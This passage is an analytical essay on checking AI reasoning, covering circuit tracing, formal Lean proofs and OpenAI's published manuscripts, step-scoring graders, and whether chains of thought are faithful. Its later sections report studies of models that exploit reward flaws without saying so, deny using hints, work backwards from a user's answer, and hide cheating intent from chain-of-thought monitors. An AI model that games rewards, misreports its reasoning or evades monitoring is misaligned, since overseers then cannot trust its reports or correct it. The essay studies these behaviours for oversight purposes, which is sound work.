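A traced mechanism can also show where a model is likely to fail. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude treats a question as one it cannot answer by default, and that features for well-known people and things suppress this default. In one case, the model made up an answer when asked to name a paper by a certain author, apparently because the familiar name suppressed the default even though the model lacked the information to answer. This suggests testing the model on people whose names appear often in its training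 data with little other information, a group that an overall accuracy figure would not identify.

### How often the tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these explain only a small fraction of what happens in the model. The researchers call them a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, although these patterns determine what information the model carries over from earlier words. A graph may therefore not show why the model drew on one word instead of another.

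A failure to find steps is hard to interpret, because the model may have no separate steps for that prompt or the method may have missed them. An assessor checking a particular answer also can't choose the prompt, which might well be among the three quarters on which the method fails.

Even a published explanation may fail closer testing. Researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, the smallest part of a network that accounts for its behaviour on a task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) defines a circuit as faithful if disabling all the connections outside it leaves the model's performance on the task unchanged. Two methods may find circuits that largely overlap but differ in faithfulness, so overlap with a known circuit isn't enough to establish that a circuit is faithful. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested six published circuits for faithfulness and related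 properties. Circuits that programmers had built into a model behaved as expected, but those that researchers had discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

The result can depend on how researchers disable the rest of the network. Suppose a unit receives 3 from the circuit and 2 from the rest of the network, and switches on when the total exceeds 4. If researchers set the rest of the network to zero, the unit stays off and the circuit looks incomplete. If they set it to its average, which might be 2, the unit switches on and the circuit looks sufficient. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* examined three known circuits and found that such choices strongly affected their measured faithfulness. Two of the circuits were much less faithful than earlier work had reported.

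Better tools may not remove every obstacle to finding circuits. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs that finding concise circuits is typically NP-hard or worse, which means no known method can solve every case quickly. These results concern worst cases, so they don't rule out finding a circuit in a particular network.

### Swapping one intermediate concept for another

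A method from July 2026 makes intermediate steps easier to look for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues measure how a small change in a model's activations at one layer affects its tendency to produce each token, now or later in the text. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in activation space. If an activation pattern points strongly in the "spider" direction, the model would often write "spider" given a suitable context.

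One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The "spider" direction becomes active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swap the activations along the "spider" and "ant" directions. If these were 5 and 1, they would become 1 and 5, and everything outside the two directions would stay the same. The model's answer then changes from 8 to 6.

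Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the intermediate with a random alternative of the same kind. The model's top answer changed to match the replacement in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the "spider" direction simply contains some of the answer "8". Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, as we would expect if the model identifies the animal first and then counts its legs. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readings in that order at successively later layers.

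The researchers also tested whether one intermediate can serve several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the replacements' strength. This is some evidence of the general operations that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought reasoning requires, since several of the model's operations use the same representation. But a symbolic program that replaced one country with another would succeed every time.

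Much of the model's processing does not work this way. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in an internal representation while the model was handling a Spanish passage. When the task was to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when the task was to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently used information about the language in both tasks, but only the first depended on the representation the researchers had changed.

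Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a division in language models' processing to the difference between the thoughts people can describe and the processing that controls their posture. Pollock likewise separated reasoning from quick modules, whose workings he exempted from rational norms. If language models have a similar division, step-by-step assessment may be appropriate for only some of their processing. However, Gurnee and colleagues cannot yet predict which tasks use which kind of processing.

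Their method also has trouble with premises that combine several concepts. Unless researchers extend it, it can detect only concepts that correspond to a single token. It also lists active concepts without showing how they fit together. An assessor who saw "John", "loves" and "Mary" on the list would not know who loves whom, and so could know every concept involved in a step without knowing the step's premise.

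### Judging a step once someone has found it

These methods partly answer Ramsey, Stich and Garon, who doubted that there is always a fact about which stored information a network used. If replacing the representation of Texas with that of California changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento, the representation of Texas contributed to the original answer. An assessor can then identify a premise, that the city is Dallas, and an intermediate conclusion, that the state is Texas.

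Finding such a step can reveal an error that a track record would miss. Suppose a model answered 8 to the question about the web-spinning animal because it had identified the animal as an octopus. The answer would count as correct in any test, just as Nelson's muddled reasoning led to a true mathematical belief. If an assessor found "octopus" where "spider" should be, they would know that the model had been lucky. If a model gave the wrong state capital, an assessor could find out whether it had chosen the wrong state or the wrong capital.

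To judge the step by a rule, the assessor would also need to know how reliable steps of that type are. One could measure this by asking a model about many cities, reading off the state it identifies for each and counting how many are correct. The swapping experiments don't provide this figure, because they measure only how often changing an intermediate changes the answer.

Even if we knew these rates, we could not simply multiply them to find how often the model's final answers are right. Suppose a model identified the right state for 98 per cent of cities and then the right capital for 97 per cent of states. If this were its only route and the errors were independent, it would reach the right capital by correct steps about 95 per cent of the time. But Claude also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Such a shortcut can correct a mistake in the two-step route or override a correct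 conclusion, and Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they investigated. The assessor would still have to test the final answers.

Tracing therefore makes it possible, in some cases, to identify a network's steps and find particular errors. It doesn't yet allow us to infer that an answer is good because its steps are good, which is the inference that makes checking a proof so useful.

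### Whether the network works as the world does

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that an account of a network's steps can't be treated as an account of the world, even when the network is perfectly reliable and the account is perfectly faithful. Reliability means that the network's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness means that the explanation matches the network. Neither shows that the network reaches its predictions in the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

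People can use a clock, for example, to predict reliably when the sun will be highest. Someone with a perfect description of its gears would understand the clock but would not have learned that the Earth rotates. Oh and Jin apply the same reasoning to circuits. A circuit provides more information about a network than a list of its most important inputs does, but that information is still only about the network.

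They allow that a faithful explanation can suggest how a phenomenon might work. To support a claim that it does work that way, scientists need something else, such as an established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. Oh was more optimistic in tone in a 2024 paper, arguing that explanations of a trained model can produce scientific understanding without revealing its whole mechanism. But Oh also required rigorous empirical testing, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

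The argument is most convincing when a model is reliable only about situations that nobody has disturbed. A model that also correctly predicted the result of every possible intervention would capture at least part of what Oh and Jin mean by structure, which includes how outcomes would change under different conditions. It might still calculate those results by a different mechanism.

Oh and Jin agree with reliabilists that a person can be justified in believing a model's prediction without knowing why it is right, and their conclusion does not make reliable predictions less trustworthy. It does mean that someone assessing individual steps must ask separately whether a step leads to true conclusions and whether it matches a process in the world. A step may do the first without the second, as a doctor's rule of thumb often does, and it can then be good for prediction even if it would be a bad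 explanation.

### Checking assumptions instead of steps

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, thinks that scientists need to understand a model's assumptions, meaning everything necessary to reproduce its predictions, and that looking for every internal step is usually the wrong aim. Computers carry out millions of operations to derive predictions from scientific theories, and no expert follows them all. Scientists don't need to, because a few equations determine the results and they know which details of the calculation make no difference.

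Scorzato argues that every estimate of error depends on such assumptions, because infinitely many models fit any set of data. Suppose we observe that y is 0, 1 and 2 when x is 0, 1 and 2. Both y = x and y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) fit these observations exactly, but at x = 3 the first predicts 3 and the second predicts 9. We can't choose between them from the data alone, so scientists also consider how simple each model is and how well it fits with the rest of science.

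Scorzato therefore wants assessors to combine error analysis with an analysis of the model's assumptions. They would first decide which alternative models are worth considering, then calculate how uncertain the predictions are given those alternatives. This is manageable for a theory with few assumptions. A large neural network may have billions of weights, and researchers don't know which details of its training affect its outputs. Until they do, Scorzato counts all the weights, or the starting weights and the training data, among the network's assumptions. So many assumptions allow a vast number of alternatives, and nobody knows which to include.

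This argument applies when someone wants to rely on the network beyond the cases in use. It does not undermine a confidence interval from a random sample of those cases, because the interval doesn't depend on the number of weights.

Research on circuits could help here by replacing a long list of weights with a short description. The modular-addition network is the ideal case, because a few lines of trigonometry predict what it will do with any pair of numbers. But Lindsey and colleagues concluded that describing Claude's mechanisms faithfully appears to require an overwhelmingly large graph, even for fairly simple prompts. By Scorzato's standard, such a graph would do little to help predict the model's behaviour in new circumstances, even if every link were correct.

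## Checking the reasoning and proofs that a network writes out

Language models can also write out their reasoning in words or mathematical symbols, and a reader who knows the subject can check it without examining the model's weights. Researchers call reasoning that a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. It seems to provide what the second stage of the classical order needs, because it contains premises and conclusions that a reader can identify.

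A good written argument doesn't show how its writer reached the answer, whether the writer is a person or a network. When a model makes a mistake, its bad argument may accurately reflect how it went wrong.

### Valid text and the process behind it

Suppose a user asks a model to multiply 47 by 86, and the model writes a few steps before answering. The steps may be valid or invalid, and the answer may or may not have depended on them:

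| Written steps | The answer depended on the steps | The answer came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The model writes 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, and adds them to get 4,042. | The user mentions that a friend got 4,042. The model adopts this answer and writes the same correct steps. |
| Invalid | The model writes 47 × 6 = 292 and therefore answers 4,052. | The user mentions that a friend got 4,052. The model adopts this answer and writes 47 × 6 = 292 to make the sum fit. |

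The two cases in each row contain the same text, so nobody can tell them apart by reading it.

Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's answer. They asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round the result down, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4. The attribution graph indicated that it had derived the 0.8 from the user's 4. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

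Researchers can also test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, and then had the model answer. The answer changed often on some tasks but seldom on others. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored its written reasoning, because it may have had a second way to reach the same answer, as Claude did when it answered "Austin" to the prompt about Dallas.

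The assessor's question determines which of these distinctions matters. Someone who needs the product of 47 and 86 can check the steps and ignore where they came from. But judging whether the model can multiply requires knowing whether it used those steps to reach its answer, since the next user may not supply one.

### Proofs that a program can check

Validity is easiest to establish when a model writes a formal proof in a language such as Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program at Lean's core checks each step against fixed rules and reports an error if any step fails. An author can still leave a gap by using the keyword "sorry" or adding an unproved axiom, so a reader also has to check for both.

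Checking a proof in Lean doesn't require any trust in the network. Suppose a model produces a valid proof of a theorem in 1 of 200 independent attempts, on average. In 1,000 attempts, it has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one valid proof. Lean rejects the failures, and any proof that passes is as good as one from a model that always succeeds. The reader still has to trust Lean's rules and the program that applies them, but people can examine these once and use them for every later proof.

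Duede notes that if people can verify a network's outputs independently, the network's opacity is irrelevant to whether they should believe those outputs. How useful this is depends on how much work it takes to verify them. Someone can verify that a photograph shows a dog by looking at it, but then they no longer need the classifier. With proofs, however, a program may be able to check in minutes what took a mathematician years to find.

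### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a formal proof in Lean, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure in late November.

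We can learn little about the model's reliability from the number of published results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks OpenAI should also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands. Without them, mathematicians have no track record to help them judge an unchecked manuscript. The missing failures don't affect results that Lean has checked, because a valid proof is valid however many attempts came before it.

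The manuscripts soon turned out to contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), revised another fourteen. These 17 manuscripts are about 2.4 per cent of the total, but this figure counts only the faults found by then, so it is not an error rate. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the proofs that Lean has not verified.

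Experts can check these proofs by reading them, but this is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He found only seven relevant and only one formally verified, and warned that the community would take time to accept the results. Earlier, in February, when OpenAI tried a model on ten research-level problems, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

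Outsiders cannot review a proof without its text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a later OpenAI claim about Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics. OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until OpenAI releases the proof, everyone else has to rely on the word of those who have seen it.

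### What a formal proof leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether the statement expresses what its author meant. When Lean divides natural numbers, for example, it rounds down, so 1/2 is 0 and Lean accepts a proof that 1/2 + 1/2 = 0. The proof is valid, but anyone who meant ordinary fractions has proved the wrong theorem. Research mathematics often depends on long series of definitions, and a small mistake in any of them can change what the final theorem means.

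Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not match the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. The factoring is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. Astra returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted the proof although the written argument was wrong.

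A model that has to produce a proof Lean will accept can revise its attempt until it passes, using the written argument only as a guide. Lean checks only the formal proof, so it can't distinguish a faithful translation from one that fixes errors in the written argument without flagging them.

The problem also affects a much more important result. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI released the proof both as a written paper and in Lean, and Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function's first m derivatives using up to m + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean result uses up to m + 5. Counting more derivatives can only make the bound larger, so the Lean result is weaker and doesn't establish the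 paper's lemma. For another estimate, the Lean proof uses a different argument and reaches a different bound.

The paper may still be correct, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, but they think the written proof needs the same peer review as any other. OpenAI has replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, mathematicians have good reason to believe the theorem, but anyone who wants to use a lemma from the paper elsewhere still has to check that lemma.

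Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can do this in every case. Their result likewise concerns a method that would work for every text, so people can still compare a particular paper with its formal version. Bastounis and colleagues did so with help from Astra, which took about three minutes to report each of the two Navier–Stokes discrepancies they describe.

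### Graders for answers and graders for steps

Most chains of thought are informal, so a program like Lean cannot check them directly. Developers often train another neural network to grade them instead. An answer-scoring grader, or outcome reward model, learns from solutions labelled only by whether the final answer is right. A step-scoring grader, or process reward model, learns from solutions with labels on the individual steps. Developers can use either to choose the best of several solutions or to reward a model during training.

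The difference between scoring answers and scoring steps matters when bad reasoning leads to the right answer. A pupil might simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes. The answer is correct, but the same method would turn 26/63 into 2/3, which is wrong. The training data for an answer-scoring grader would count the 16/64 solution as a success, while the training data for a step-scoring grader would mark the crossing-out as a mistake.

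Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each reasoning step in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained models on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained faulty reasoning. Feedback on answers alone produced about as many correct answers as feedback on steps, and needed fewer labels. But getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on steps or a learned grader that imitated it. Compared with the best earlier results, they reduced wrong answers from 16.8 to 12.7 per cent, and faulty reasoning among solutions with right answers from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent.

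Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. A grader trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution. For example, three steps with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60 would give a score of 0.58, so one doubtful step can lower the score a lot.

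The researchers then had the grader choose from 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Its choices had the right final answer 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for an answer-scoring grader and 69.6 per cent for taking the most common answer. The two graders had learned from different sets of solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the step labels. In a smaller experiment that controlled for this, step labels again worked better. Both experiments measured whether the chosen solution ended in the right answer, so they didn't directly measure how well a grader finds mistakes.

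### Finding the first wrong step

It isn't always clear which steps to call wrong. Suppose someone calculating 47 × 86 writes 47 × 6 = 292 instead of 282, then correctly adds 3,760 and 292. The addition is a good step by Goldman's standard of conditional reliability, because it would lead to a true result if its inputs were true, but it gives the wrong answer for 47 × 86. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this difficulty by labelling each step together with all the steps before it. Every label from the first error onwards is then "wrong", and the grader's task is to find where that error occurs.

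ProcessBench, a common test of the ability to check written reasoning, contains solutions that language models wrote to mathematical problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that each solution is labeled with the position of its first error or as having none. The main score, F1, combines a grader's accuracy on faulty solutions (a) and its accuracy on correct ones (b) as 2ab/(a + b). A grader that approves everything has a = 0 and b = 1, so it scores zero. One with a = 0.6 and b = 0.9 scores 0.72.

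Graders often give too much credit. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) traces this partly to the training data. Even a failed solution usually contains several correct steps before its first serious error. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step eight, the first seven steps deserve a good mark. Training data with many such solutions therefore contains far more good steps than bad ones, and a grader trained on it may learn to reward fluent, plausible text.

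A recent experiment compared judging steps with locating the first error. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested several models on 100 artificial solutions of 7 to 10 steps each:

| Model | Accuracy on all steps | Accuracy in finding the first unsupported step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 | 0.941 | 0.825 |
| GPT-4o | 0.479 | 0.160 |

The paper concludes that finding the first error is more than ordinary step classification. That may be true, but much of the gap could come from mistakes compounding across steps. To find a first error at step three, a grader has to judge all three steps correctly. If its mistakes were independent and it judged each step correctly with probability 0.941, it would succeed with probability 0.941³, or about 0.83. We would need to know where the errors were in the 100 solutions to tell whether locating them requires a separate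 skill.

Gemini-3.1 was the strongest model in that test, and newer ones may do better. Labels for individual steps still seem to matter. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that its method beat an ordinary step-scoring grader trained under the same conditions by 9.2 per cent on ProcessBench. But the best overall result came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on a large additional set of step labels. A grader trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly.

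Unlike Lean, even a good grader can approve invalid proofs. Suppose a grader checks the model that produces a valid proof in 1 of 200 attempts, and approves every valid proof and 2 per cent of the invalid ones. In 1,000 attempts, the grader will approve about 5 valid proofs and 20 invalid ones, so only about a fifth of the approved proofs will be valid. The grader is itself a neural network, and its users know how reliable it is only from its track record. Checking steps in this way therefore still depends on an overall reliability estimate, but for the grader rather than the model that wrote the steps.

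### Whether models mention the hints they use

Graders assess only the text, so even a perfect grader could not show that a model used the steps it wrote. Researchers study this by giving models a hint and checking whether their chains of thought mention it. If a model changes its answer because of the hint but never mentions it, the text omits something that affected the answer.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) did an early version of this experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one variant, they showed models example questions whose correct answer was always option A before asking a new question. In another, the user suggested an answer. These biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

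Those models were built before developers began training language models to reason at length. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with models trained this way in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor had chosen a certain option. When the hint led a model to switch to the suggested option, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both rates are much higher than one in 426, but both models still usually omitted the hint.

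The researchers also trained a model in environments where it could earn a high reward by exploiting a flaw. It learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases. In five of the six environments, it mentioned this in its written reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time, so an assessor who read only the reasoning would have missed nearly all the cheating there.

*Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (Walden, 2026) extended the hint experiments by questioning models directly. The models often denied relying on a hint even when they were allowed to use it and their answers showed that they had. "Lie" may be too strong a word, since a model might lack access to what influenced its answer, as people often do. But the result suggests that asking a model how it reached an answer isn't a reliable way to learn what its chain of thought left out.

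An omitted hint is less of a problem for someone who only wants to check the answer. If the hint is wrong, no valid argument from true premises can lead to the answer it suggests, so the text must contain a false premise or a bad step, or fail to support the answer at all. A careful enough reader could notice this without knowing about the hint. If the hint is right, the text may be flawless and the answer correct. But the reader cannot learn from the text whether the model would have succeeded without the hint, which matters for predicting how it will do on the next question.

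### When the answer depends on the written steps

In these experiments, a model could copy the suggested option without writing anything about it. Some researchers therefore think the results are weak evidence about tasks that a model can't do without writing. A person can easily hide the reason for choosing option C, but would find it much harder to do a page of long division without writing down any intermediate results.

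The design of language models partly supports this reply. A model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence. When it writes an intermediate result, it can read that result and continue from there. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that writing enough intermediate tokens lets this kind of network solve problems that, under standard assumptions in computer science, it could not solve by answering immediately.

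*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner et al., 2025) repeated earlier hint experiments but made the hints harder to use, so that a model had to do some reasoning to benefit from them. The models then revealed this reasoning in their text. They could learn to hide it, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people. METR similarly reported in 2025 that when models had to work out a complicated hint, their chains of thought almost always showed that they had used it.

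This seems at odds with another finding by Chen and colleagues, who found that models mentioned hints less often on the harder of two sets of questions. But the relevant factor is whether a model needs to write in order to use the hint, not how hard the question would be without it. A hard question can come with an easy hint. For example, a model that cannot solve a physics problem may still copy an option that a professor recommends.

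A more serious difficulty is that a model may need to write tokens but not use their ordinary meaning. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small networks to solve two artificial problems by writing rows of dots before the answer. The networks could not solve these problems when they had to answer immediately. The dots gave them room for more computation, but a reader could not learn anything about that computation from the dots. The result shows that such hidden computation is possible, but the networks were hard to train to do it, so it does not show that current language models commonly do the same.

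Training can also make the text less informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalized a model during training when its chain of thought showed that it intended to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it. Rewarding a model for steps that a grader rates highly may cause a similar problem, since the model could learn to write such steps without relying on them.

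The tasks that require writing also change as models improve. The Claude models that Gurnee and colleagues studied could identify an animal and count its legs before writing anything, and a model that can do more without writing has less need to write out its steps. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than that of earlier models.

Assessors can test how much a model depends on writing. Suppose it solves 5 of 100 problems when it has to answer immediately and 90 when it may write first. At least 85 of its correct answers depended on writing something. To find out whether they depended on what the text means, an assessor can change a number in the middle of the text and have the model continue from there. If changing 282 to 292 changes the answer from 4,042 to 4,052, the model used that line.
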